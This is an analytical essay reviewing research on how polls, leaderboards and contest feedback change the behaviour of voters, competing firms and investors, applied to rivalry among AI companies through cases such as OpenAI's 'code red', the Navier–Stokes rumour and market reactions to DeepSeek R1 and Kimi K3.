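Most polls come out before anyone knows the result, so they give readers less certain information. In *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour*, Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2017) tested how such polls affect voters, using 3,011 Danes in January 2014. Four groups each read a different invented newspaper article, which reported either that the Social Democrats, then at about 21%, had gained or lost five percentage points, or that the Conservatives, at about 4%, had gained or lost two. A fifth group read no article.

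For both parties, people who read about a gain were more likely to say they would vote for the party than people who read about a loss. When Dahlgaard and colleagues combined the results for the two parties, news of a gain raised support compared with no news, while news of a loss made no clear difference. Each article also included a graph and comments from a political scientist, so the experiment measured the effect of news coverage of a poll. The poll result alone might have had a smaller effect. The experiment also measured only how people said they would vote when asked immediately after reading.

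The Danish articles were about a party's trend, and a party can rise in the polls while still far behind. Barnfield, in *The Bandwagon Effect*, found that trend and position can have opposite effects. In the 2017 British election, voters who saw polls showing Labour gaining support became more likely to vote Labour. In the 2020 American election, voters who saw polls showing Joe Biden ahead in their state became less likely to vote for him. A study that mixed the two kinds of news could easily find no effect.

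The effect of a poll also depends on its subject. In late 2011, a survey experiment told 234 Americans that a randomly chosen share of the public, between 20% and 80%, supported each of three policies. People who saw the highest figure were about 8 points more favorable to the policy than people who saw the lowest. This was a small effect for such an extreme contrast, and most of it came from free trade, where the difference was 13.5 points. The effects for troop withdrawals from Afghanistan and public funding of elections were too small to distinguish from chance. Opinions on free trade were less closely tied to party, and more people started out undecided about it.

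Simulated campaigns give researchers more control. For *The Power of Polls?* (2021), Roy, Singh and Fournier ran ten experiments in six countries in which only some participants could see polls. But simulations are less realistic. Participants may rely on a poll because they know little else about the candidates, and they don't have to live with the winner. Experiments with real organizations avoid part of this problem. Lammers and colleagues describe one in which people were more likely to donate to charities that most other participants had supported.

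Opposite reactions to polls can also cancel out, so that vote totals hide them. Lammers and colleagues asked 1,007 Polish voters about their choice a month before the 2019 parliamentary election and again just after it. About 9% of them moved from one of the two leading parties to a trailing one, and about 8% moved the other way. Although about one voter in six had switched, the leading parties' combined share hardly changed, going from 64.1% to 62.8%. These people may have switched for reasons unrelated to polls.

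This may partly explain why studies of whole electorates disagree. Results from India, for example, show the opposite effect from those in Brazil. Indian states stopped publishing polls at different times, and according to Lammers and colleagues, trailing parties did better where voters could still see the polls.

### First place by a handful of votes

Many French elections have two rounds, and in local and parliamentary contests three or four candidates can reach the second. When two candidates almost tie in the first round, which of them comes first is largely luck, so any later difference between narrow first-round winners and losers must come mostly from the ranking itself.

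Pons found in *Rankings Matter Even When They Shouldn't* that candidates who barely came first in the first round were 5.6 percentage points more likely to stay in the race, and 5.8 points more likely to win the election, than candidates who barely came second. Barely coming second instead of third had larger effects, raising the chance of staying in by 23.5 points and the chance of winning by 9.9.

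Much of the effect of first-round rankings occurs before anyone votes in the second round. Pons, Granzier and Tricaud (2023), in *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects*, attribute the effects partly to allied parties, which use the ranking to agree on who should drop out. Voters can also use it to avoid splitting their support. Neither explanation applies when only two candidates qualify, but the effects remain strong in those races, which suggests that some people simply want to vote for the winner. The paper reports similar results in 19 other countries.

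### Close polls and turnout

The best field evidence for a closeness effect comes from Swiss referendums. In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) used records from Geneva, where about 90% of voters vote by post and officials count the incoming ballots every day. The last national poll usually comes out eleven days before a referendum, so the researchers could see how many people voted each day before and after it, for 52 election days between 2001 and 2019.

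Before the polls came out, turnout was about the same whether the coming poll would be close or not. On each of the three days afterwards, turnout was about 0.4 percentage points higher if the losing side had 46% in the poll instead of 38%, for a total of 1.2 points. There is weaker evidence that these were extra voters rather than people voting sooner than they had planned.

Close polls could also raise turnout indirectly, by making campaigns try harder. Bursztyn and colleagues counted political advertisements in Geneva's two main newspapers and found that they increased after a close poll, but only on the third day. Turnout had already risen by then, so advertising can't explain the initial increase.

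Switzerland had no widely published national polls until 1998, which allowed a second test. Before then, people had to judge how close a referendum was from the opinions around them. This worked only in towns that usually voted like the rest of the country. The table shows how much higher turnout was when a referendum was closer by one standard deviation, a measure of how much closeness typically varies.

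| Type of municipality | Before national polls | With national polls |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of the country | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Untypical of the country | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |

Polls had the largest effect where people had the least reliable information of their own. The figures for the years before polls are imprecise, but the gap between the two kinds of town changed by a statistically significant amount.

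Close polls also produced an underdog effect. Turnout rose more in places that leaned toward the trailing side, and that side did better there. The effect was small. Between two municipalities whose support for the trailing parties differed by 20 points, a poll closer by one standard deviation widened the difference in turnout by about a quarter of a point and the difference in votes for the trailing side by about 1.3 points. Still, in a simulation by Bursztyn and colleagues, three referendums, two on immigration and one on pensions, would have gone the other way if the polls had shown only average closeness.

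Two earlier field experiments told randomly chosen voters how close an election was and found no effect on turnout. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the voters who weren't told may have learned the same thing from the news. If so, the experiments mainly tested the effect of hearing it a second time, and learning it for the first time could still affect turnout.

Closeness matters to voters even though a single vote has almost no chance of deciding a national referendum. Bursztyn and colleagues think that people either overestimate that chance or expect to discuss the vote with others afterwards. Voters in the French territories, by contrast, knew that the contest was over. The two findings are consistent, but the French one is about certainty, so it isn't a good estimate of the effect of a merely lopsided poll.

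### Why voters follow or desert a leader

Researchers have proposed several motives for supporting a leading candidate. People may enjoy being on the winning side. They may infer that a candidate with many supporters is probably a good one. They may also vote strategically, giving up a favorite who can't win to influence the choice between those who can. Other voters may support the side that is behind because they feel it is unfair for it to get so little, or because they want to stop any party from becoming too powerful.

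Lammers and colleagues measured these motives in their Polish sample before the election. Among people who started with a trailing party, only political knowledge clearly predicted who would move to a leading one. The odds of moving were 39% lower for people who scored one standard deviation higher on a quiz about Polish politics. The need to belong to a group made no difference, which counts against the popular idea that voters switch to join a crowd. Among people who started with a leading party, only a belief in equality clearly predicted a move to a trailing one. The odds were 55% higher for each standard deviation increase in that belief. The wish to prevent a monopoly of power had no clear effect.

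The finding about knowledge fits the idea that people infer quality from popularity, because those who know little about the parties have the most to gain from a shortcut. The Danish experiment is some evidence against this idea, since people with more education reacted much like everyone else, though education is only a rough measure of political knowledge.

Two follow-up experiments, with 402 participants in the United States and Europe, used an imaginary election to an organization's board. Participants read that either 90% or 10% of the other voters supported their candidate. Some then imagined that they had forgotten a little about the election, and others imagined that they had come to think it fair to include both candidates in important decisions. In the American version, supporters of the trailing candidate rated their likelihood of switching to the leader at 4.0 out of 7 if they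 imagined forgetting and 2.9 if they imagined thinking about fairness. Supporters of the leader rated their likelihood of switching to the underdog at 2.4 if they imagined forgetting and 3.6 if they imagined thinking about fairness. The European results were weaker, and the one for switching to the underdog was not statistically significant.

These experiments add less than they seem to, because telling people that it would be fair to include both candidates comes close to asking them to help the loser. Lammers and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently in real elections, where nobody tells them how to think.

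The laboratory studies that Morton and colleagues review also provide little evidence of a general urge to conform. Participants voted with the majority when experimenters rewarded them for it. In another experiment with groups of three, later voters often abstained, but they did not ignore their own information to follow the leader.

### From voters to AI companies

An AI company reading a leaderboard is like a candidate reading a poll, because it competes with the leader and doesn't choose whether to support it. The closest counterparts to voters are those who choose among companies, such as customers, investors and engineers looking for jobs. Governments resemble both, because they buy AI models and also support their own country's developers.

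AI also has far fewer decision-makers than an election. In Poland, about 90 of the 1,007 voters moved one way and 80 moved the other, so their choices nearly canceled out. With only a few leading AI companies, one executive who doubles a budget after reading a ranking could outweigh everyone else's reaction. Research on voters can therefore suggest which reactions to look for, but its averages can't predict what any particular company will do.

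The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that people infer quality from standings. A buyer who can't judge AI models may choose the top-ranked one, as poorly informed voters seem to do with parties. The Polish results suggest this would be most common among inexperienced buyers, while a large software company can test models on its own work. The effect might be stronger than in elections, because a test score is more direct evidence of quality than a candidate's popularity is. A model's rank can't sway votes on Arena, however, because voting there is blind.

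The French results on near-ties suggest that first place could attract customers even when the lead means very little, such as 10 points on Arena. Rankings may matter even more among the companies behind the leader. French parties use rankings to decide which ally should withdraw, and a government with too few chips for all its AI companies could similarly give most of them to the highest-ranked company. That would strengthen the main challenger and could narrow its gap with the leader.

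News about trends may also have a separate effect. If customers react like the Danish and British voters, a report that a trailing company is catching up could win it business, while a report that the leader is still ahead might not help the leader.

The closeness effect could also apply to AI companies, which have a better reason than voters to respond to a close race, because extra work by a leading developer can change who is ahead, while one Swiss ballot almost never changes the result. The best parallel in the Swiss data is with the campaigns, which are few, organized and able to spend more when a race is tight. But the evidence about them is thin, with a clear increase in advertising on only one day, in two newspapers. Turnout is the closest equivalent to the pace of AI development, since both sides can raise it without changing the gap between them. But turnout can't exceed 100%, and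 voting takes each person very little time or effort, so the size of the Swiss effect is almost no guide to how much more a company would spend.

Published figures should matter most to people who have no good information of their own, as they did in the atypical Swiss towns. AI developers can test their rivals' released models and know how good their own unreleased ones are, so they may learn little from a leaderboard, while officials and small investors could learn a lot.

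Other findings have no clear counterpart in AI. The French overseas voters stayed at home because the election was over. AI development has no polling day, and a lead estimate is far less certain than the 8 p.m. forecast, so a company that is six months behind has not lost in the same sense. It might still give up, but because catching up would cost too much rather than because the outcome was settled.

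Sympathy is an equally poor predictor of how much a government will support its trailing companies. A government that pays for their chips wants them to win, or at least wants to avoid depending on foreign companies. The gap may shrink as it would with an underdog effect among voters, but studies of fairness can't show how much the government will spend.

Elections also have nothing like safety testing, and a voter who rushes through a ballot puts nobody else at risk, so none of these studies can show whether competitors in a close race become less careful.

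## How competitors change their effort when they see who is ahead

A voter who learns who is ahead can simply join the winning side, but a company has to decide how much more to spend on competing. Economists began to analyze this decision in the 1980s with models of patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to finish takes the whole prize. (In this literature, "race" means only a contest to finish first.)

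Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a very small head start can decide a patent race. Suppose that progress depends only on spending and each of two equally capable firms can see how far the other has got. The leader can match whatever the follower spends and still finish first, so the follower gives up and the leader slows to the pace it would have chosen without a rival. Harris and Vickers (1985) found much the same for firms that take turns to move.

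Research also depends on luck, which Harris and Vickers modeled in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In several versions of their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes.

### A contest for two breakthroughs

Suppose two firms are competing for $100 million, which goes to the first to make two breakthroughs. They compete for one breakthrough at a time, and a firm's chance of making it equals its share of what the two firms spend on it. If the next breakthrough is worth a to one firm and b to the other, neither firm can gain by changing its spending when they spend

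a²b / (a + b)² and ab² / (a + b)².

In the final round, with the score at 1–1, the next breakthrough is worth the full $100 million to both firms, so each spends $25 million. Each then has an even chance of winning and an expected profit of $25 million.

At 1–0, the leader gets $100 million if it makes the next breakthrough. If the follower makes it, the leader is in a level contest worth $25 million, so the breakthrough is worth $75 million to the leader. The follower gets only that level contest if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so the breakthrough is worth $25 million to the follower. The same reasoning gives the spending at 0–0:

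| Score | Leader spends ($ million) | Follower spends ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| 1–0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| 1–1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

Firms spend the most when they are tied 1–1, because the next breakthrough decides who wins the whole prize. A firm that is behind spends little, because catching up would only bring it into an expensive contest on equal terms. The leader then spends less too, but it still makes the next breakthrough three times out of four. The first breakthrough therefore slows the pace and makes the gap more likely to widen than to close.

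Publishing how many breakthroughs each firm has made could raise or lower spending, depending on what the firms believed before. A firm with one breakthrough that doesn't know whether its rival has one would try harder if it learned that its rival had one too, and could relax if it learned that its rival had none.

A follower has more reason to keep competing if it can leapfrog the leader, or overtake it in a single step. Fudenberg and his co-authors found that this can sustain competition, for instance when a follower can work for a while before the leader notices. Suppose that at 1–0 a breakthrough by the follower would make the leader's earlier work obsolete, so the two firms would swap places. The follower would then spend $10.5 million instead of $4.7 million, and the leader $21.1 million instead of $14.1 million. Total spending would be almost as high as when the firms were tied at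 0–0.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, applies the same distinction to AI laboratories. In Ding's model, evidence that a competitor has advanced makes a laboratory more willing to speed up if it can still catch up, but discourages it if the lead is insurmountable. Ding also cites recent work on patent races by Shao and colleagues, in which firms disclose their progress when doing so is likely to deter rivals. If AI companies behave this way, they will tend to announce the leads that discourage their competitors.

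### Kaggle contests with and without a leaderboard

The website Kaggle hosts contests in which teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Each team can submit several solutions during a contest, and a public leaderboard shows everyone's scores as they come in. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied 57 of these contests, with prizes from $1,000 to $500,000 and an average of 894 teams per contest.

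Teams that fell behind were more likely to quit. The chance that a team's latest submission would be its last was about 3 percentage points higher for each standard deviation by which its score trailed the best one. But being behind made almost no difference among teams in the top quarter of scores.

Lemus and Marshall also found that after someone raised the top score sharply, submissions fell by about 2% overall, but teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more. Some of that increase may arise because the teams that keep working after a setback are the most likely to finish near the top.

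All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall built a model to estimate what would have happened without one. After each submission, a player in the model weighs the effort of another attempt against how much it would improve the chance of winning, and either continues or quits. Lemus and Marshall estimated this effort and the players' abilities separately for each contest, then simulated the contest with and without the leaderboard.

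On average, the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the top score by 1.7%. The extra submissions came mainly from the stronger players. A strong player who can't see the other scores may stop after a good result without knowing that someone else has a better one. Weaker players seemed to quit earlier when they could see the scores, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

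The effect varied a lot between contests, and in about a fifth of them the leaderboard lowered the top score. It increased submissions most where each attempt was expensive relative to the prize and where strong players' scores varied widely from one attempt to the next. Lemus and Marshall explain that information is worth more when a wasted attempt costs more. When scores vary widely, the lead changes often, so a player who is behind has more reason to continue. This is close to what the theory of leapfrogging predicts.

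Both conditions seem to hold in AI, where training a leading model is very expensive and new methods can reorder the rankings. But more effort does not necessarily make progress much faster, since 20% more attempts improved the top score by less than 2%.

To check the model, Lemus and Marshall ran 44 contests of their own with 220 students, five to a contest. The students had ten days to reconstruct a mathematical function from some of its points, and the most accurate won a $50 gift card. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had a leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with 8 in the others. Their top scores were also higher, by about 30% of the average top score.

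These effects are far larger than the model's, and rivalry may not explain all of the difference. Students in the contests without a leaderboard got no feedback at all, while players in the model always know their own scores. Some students with a leaderboard may have kept going because they could see themselves improving. AI companies always know how their own systems perform, so the model's comparison is closer to their situation.

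### Who tries harder when competition increases

A competitor can also learn that more rivals have entered. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, used records of 2,775 programmers in 755 contests on TopCoder, a website that randomly assigned contestants to groups of different sizes. Most programmers did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

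A theoretical model had predicted this pattern. The weakest contestants have little chance of winning, so another rival hardly affects them. Those in the middle already face many opponents of similar ability, and one more can make the effort not worthwhile. The best contestants expect to win comfortably and can work a little harder to protect their position.

The study measured the effect of adding competitors, not the effect of news about who leads. Still, both its findings and the Kaggle results indicate that greater competitive pressure can discourage most participants while motivating the best to try harder. A few companies produce the most capable AI models, so smaller developers could give up without slowing progress at the frontier.

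An outstanding opponent can affect competitors differently than a larger field does. Boudreau and colleagues cite two studies in which people performed worse against "superstars", and a third in which leaders reduced their effort as their lead grew.

### Leaders who stop trying

*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) studies contests in which players pay for each attempt, the quality of the result is random, and the best result at the deadline wins. A leader in such a contest may gain nothing from another attempt, because its existing score still counts and the new one may be lower. In a patent race, by contrast, a leader's next breakthrough brings it closer to the finish.

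Their formulas for the final round show how effort changes with the leader's score. Suppose the prize is $100 and one more attempt costs $10. The table gives the expected gain from that attempt before subtracting its cost, taking account of what the other player will do:

| Chance that a new attempt beats the leader's score | Gain to the leader | Gain to the follower | Who tries |
|---|---|---|---|
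| 80% | $32 | $48 | Both |
| 30% | $4.50 | $30 | Only the follower |
| 8% | $0 | $8 | Neither |

In the laboratory, people mostly behaved as the theory predicted. Followers were more likely than leaders to make another attempt, and both tried less as the leader's score rose.

Hudja and colleagues also show that a leaderboard can make the winning result worse in a short contest but improves it in a long enough one. A follower with few rounds left gives up at a lower leading score than one with many rounds to go, while players who can't see the leading score keep trying. The experiment tested settings in which theory predicted that a leaderboard would do harm, and the results largely matched that prediction. Kaggle contests usually last about three months, which may be long enough for the benefits to outweigh the harm.

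In groups of four, people prone to the sunk-cost fallacy (continuing because of money already spent) made more attempts when they were behind. A company that has committed billions of dollars to data centers might make the same mistake.

AI development has features of both kinds of contest. A leaderboard records the best model so far, which gives the leader some reason to rest, but research results accumulate, and the leader can build on them. So theory doesn't settle whether news of a large gap would slow the leader or the follower more. AI also has no agreed deadline. A company that thinks the decisive advance will come within a year expects a much shorter contest than one that thinks it will take ten, and should be easier to discourage.

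### Delaying the news

Feedback can also come at different times. In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) ask how an organizer with one fixed prize could get the most total effort from a group of competitors. Each competitor is trying to achieve a single success, and more effort makes that success more likely, though with diminishing returns.

The best policy is to withhold all feedback during an early phase, so that even competitors who have succeeded don't know it and everyone keeps working. After that, the organizer tells competitors as soon as they succeed, and the others continue until they succeed or reach the deadline. The organizer also gives an early success a better chance of winning the prize than a late one, which rewards people for working before they know where they stand.

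In an earlier paper, the same researchers and a co-author found that in the best contests, competitors always learn of their own successes. That result assumed many competitors and a chance of success that doesn't decline with effort. The newer model has few competitors, as AI does, but nobody could keep an AI company from learning that its own system works. The more limited lesson for AI is that neither constant publicity nor complete secrecy necessarily produces the most effort, so publishing rankings less often would not necessarily slow anyone down.

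### A rumor about the Navier–Stokes equations

In the documented cases, AI companies mostly reacted by trying harder. Companies seldom announce that a rival's success has made them give up, so the record probably understates discouragement.

The clearest case is OpenAI's response to a rumor about the Millennium Prize problems. In August 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI to solve a version of a famous problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. On September 1, OpenAI researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. They started work on all the open ones the same day, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

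On September 5, about 88 hours after the first AI agents started, the agents had a proof that smooth flows under the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, can break down. The group that found it had some 10,000 agents working at once. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that a researcher at OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

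The rumor almost certainly affected the timing, because OpenAI names it as one of two inspirations. Buckmaster gives the same order of events in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, writing that OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about the pair's work had reached the company. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the pair's sessions with the company's tools. OpenAI denies looking at their work but can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

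The other inspiration was a new internal model, in training since August 28, that was much better at mathematics than its predecessors. OpenAI would probably have tried it on hard problems soon anyway. The decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes also had a separate cause, since it came after OpenAI's own agents unexpectedly solved another version of the Euler problem. The rumor may have brought the effort forward by days or weeks rather than caused it.

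The rumor was also partly wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a Millennium problem. OpenAI reacted to a lead its rivals did not have and ended up with a result that went further than theirs. A false report can therefore change who is ahead if a competitor believes it.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend more time on their write-up but released it early after learning that OpenAI knew about their progress. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster apologized that one of their three papers could "only be described as AI slop". Both sides sped up, but they were competing to use AI for mathematics, so this is only indirect evidence of how companies would react to a lead in AI itself.

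### OpenAI's "code red"

On December 1, 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sent employees a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 3, which overtook OpenAI's models on a leaderboard, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted.

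OpenAI postponed work on advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and AI agents for health and shopping. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) reported in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* that the company's code red would last eight weeks. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said that a big part of it was speeding up improvement in "focus areas within the models" (Fortune, 2025).

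In mid-December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which put it back on top of many benchmarks. The model had been in development for months, so the release was less of a quick response to losing first place than it appears. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the timing was not directly related to the code red, though the extra resources had helped. Altman had already told staff in his memo that a new model was due the following week and was outperforming Gemini in internal tests, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

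OpenAI also had reasons to worry that didn't depend on any leaderboard. The Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by the autumn, while visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November. By one estimate, OpenAI had 27% of the business market and Anthropic had 40%, although OpenAI disputed this and pointed out that the firm behind the estimate had invested in Anthropic. Users had criticized GPT-5 since its release in August, and OpenAI had declared a milder "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality before Altman's memo. OpenAI's staff could also try Gemini 3 themselves.

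There is stronger evidence that competitors change their priorities than that they increase their total effort. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, described code reds as a recurring way to focus staff on one goal. Earlier ones had followed advances by the Chinese company DeepSeek and by Anthropic. Moving people from advertising to ChatGPT's models could speed up AI progress for a few weeks, but it also delays revenue that would pay for later research. Moving them from agents only replaces one kind of AI work with another.

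Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT's figures less than OpenAI had feared, Windows Central reported. OpenAI had therefore reacted partly to a loss of customers that it had overestimated.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's actions in 2025 show how a company may respond to falling further behind. It released its Llama 4 models in April, and many developers found them disappointing compared with rival models. At the end of that month, Meta raised its planned capital spending for the year from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion. In June it agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work.

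Meta's capital spending is weak evidence of a reaction. The company announced the original $60–65 billion in January, before anyone outside it could judge Llama 4, and attributed the later increase partly to higher hardware prices. Its data centers also run the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, so it would have needed many of them even without a chatbot.

The Scale AI deal looks more like a reaction, because it came two months after the release and brought in new leadership. Meta could also have been responding to internal test results, which it would have had before any public ranking. Either way, Meta kept investing, unlike the distant follower in the simplest patent-race models. Its advertising profits let it continue after a failure, and it could reasonably expect that new researchers or a new method might put it back among the leaders.

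## How investors react to news about who leads

Meta could keep spending on AI after Llama 4 because its advertising business paid for that spending. A company that sells only AI models usually depends on outside investors, and each investor's decision depends partly on what they expect the others to do. If nobody else will pay for the company's next model, money put into the current one may be lost. A published report that a company is ahead can therefore attract money by changing what investors expect each other to do, even if investors learn nothing new about the models from it.

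### How expecting a winner can produce one

The sociologist Merton (1948) explained this kind of process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with an invented bank. The Last National Bank is solvent, but a rumor spreads that it is not. Depositors line up to withdraw their money, the line frightens other depositors, and the bank fails. Those who spread the rumor can then cite the failure as proof that they were right. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that makes people act in ways that make it true.

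The same process can work in reverse and make an AI company succeed. Investors' shares are worth more if others will fund the next, more expensive model. Engineers at the company most people expect to win can look forward to better colleagues, more computing power and shares that gain value. Customers who build software around a popular model get more compatible tools and run less risk that its developer will go out of business. All of them have a reason to choose the company others are choosing, so a company could pull ahead because people expect it to.

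Investors and customers also have reasons to avoid a popular company. Investors who buy late pay a higher price, which lowers their return. Its customers compete for the same computers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model.

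An AI company would also fail more slowly than Merton's bank. Depositors can take their money back in a day, but investors can't withdraw money that a company has already spent on a data center. They can, however, refuse to pay for the next one. Even the largest companies are vulnerable to such a refusal. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. They add that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match.

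### When expectations can outweigh a head start

If people gain by going where others go, a company with a head start might win only because it already has the most staff and customers. Krugman (1989) worked out in *History vs. Expectations* when expectations can overturn such an advantage. In his model, workers choose between two industries, one of which pays better the more people it employs. The same mathematics can describe engineers choosing between two AI companies if the larger company always pays more.

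In the model, changing jobs is costly, and more so when many people move at once, so engineers compare the cost of moving with all the extra pay they expect in the future. They may join the smaller company, and accept lower pay for a while, if they expect it to become the larger one soon enough. If changing jobs cost nothing, engineers would all go wherever they expected the others to go, and either company could win from any starting point.

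This can happen only if

i² < 4sv,

where i is the interest rate (how heavily people discount the future), s is how strongly pay depends on a company's share of engineers, and v is how fast engineers move in response to a given gain. If the condition fails, the company that starts with more than half of the engineers always wins. If it holds, there is a range of starting shares from which either company can win, depending on what people expect. With i = 0.1 and s = 1, Krugman's equations give these ranges:

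| Speed of movement (v) | A's starting shares from which either company can win |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 or less | None |
| 0.005 | 47% to 53% |
| 0.01 | 35% to 65% |
| 0.02 | 16% to 84% |
| 0.04 | Any |

At a speed of 0.01, company A could start with 40% of the engineers and still win if everyone expected it to. If it started with 30%, it would lose whatever anyone expected. A forecast can therefore change who wins when the two companies are close, but not when one is far ahead.

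AI customers can switch providers quickly. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that 70% of accounts on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, use at least two providers. But customers probably gain only a little when others choose the same model, so s is small for them. Engineers may gain more from working where others work, but they change jobs less easily. Data centers take years to build, so a company with far more computing power would keep much of its advantage for some time even if all investors turned against it.

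Within the range where either company can win, Krugman's model doesn't determine which one does. That depends on which company people come to expect will win, and a leaderboard could align their expectations. The model also has so many workers that no single one affects the outcome, while a company such as Amazon, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, can pay for a large part of an AI developer's growth by itself. Such an investor has less need to guess what others will do.

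### Giving a public number too much weight

A leaderboard is a public signal: investors all see it, and they know that the others have seen it too. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that perfectly rational people can give such a signal more weight than its accuracy justifies. In their model, people want their decisions to be close to the truth and also close to everyone else's decisions. They all see the same public signal, and each person also has some private evidence. The weight they give to the public signal is

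α / (α + β(1 − r)).

α is the precision of the public signal, and β is the precision of each person's private evidence. A signal is more precise if its errors vary less. The number r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching others. If they don't care at all, r is 0, and the formula gives the weight that makes their estimates most accurate. When the public signal and the private evidence are equally precise, the weight is 0.5 if r is 0 and 0.67 if r is 0.5.

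Suppose that investors start by giving equal weight to a leaderboard and to their own tests of the models. An investor who wants to match the others knows that they have all seen the leaderboard, but doesn't know their test results. The leaderboard is therefore the better guide to what they will do, so the investor raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.625. If everyone does the same, the best response is 0.656, and further rounds of this reasoning bring the weight to 0.67. In laboratory versions of the game, people tend to stop after a few rounds of reasoning, but the first round produces most of the overreaction.

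Suppose a company's real lead is 2 points but a noisy leaderboard shows 10. Investors' own tests show a lead of 2 points on average. The most accurate way to combine the two sources gives an average estimate of 6 points, but investors act as if the lead were 7.3. Their overreaction makes the effect of the leaderboard's error a third larger.

Morris and Shin also showed that making a public signal more precise can do harm, because people then rely on it even more. Their formulas imply that this can happen only if private evidence is more than eight times as precise as the public signal. A large software company that tests every model on its own work might have evidence that much more precise than a leaderboard, but most investors don't, so a more accurate leaderboard would help them.

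In this model, investors' decisions don't affect what they are trying to estimate, but in AI they might. If investors act as if a 2-point lead were 7.3 points, the extra money they put into the leader could help it pull further ahead. This bandwagon effect would make the leaderboard look more accurate than it was.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Officials as well as investors reacted to the two Chinese releases that caused the most alarm in the United States, but share prices make investors' reactions easier to date and measure. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared price changes around DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 with those around Kimi K3 in July 2026:

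| | R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

The American market fell by the same amount both times. Nvidia, which supplies chips to nearly every AI developer, lost the most in January 2025, while Moonshot's Chinese rivals Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax lost the most in July 2026.

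Taboga attributes the difference to cost. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) that R1 wrote, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, which other analysts later questioned. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Kimi K3's price per token was about half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 used so many tokens that running the full set of Artificial Analysis tests cost only 29% less. The news in July was that customers had another company to choose from, at roughly the existing price.

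Both models came close to the best American ones in published tests. If investors had reacted only to the narrower American lead, roughly the same companies should have lost value after each release. The difference in losses suggests that investors paid at least as much attention to what each model implied about costs and competition.

Taboga warns against treating any of these figures as the effect of a release. Companies were reporting quarterly earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also revaluing chip companies and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news could have pushed prices either way, so the true effects could be smaller or larger than the losses in the table. The differences between companies are better evidence than the overall declines, since the war is unlikely to have affected Zhipu in particular. But the figures are not adjusted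 for how much each share normally moves, and three days of trading are weak evidence when a share is volatile.

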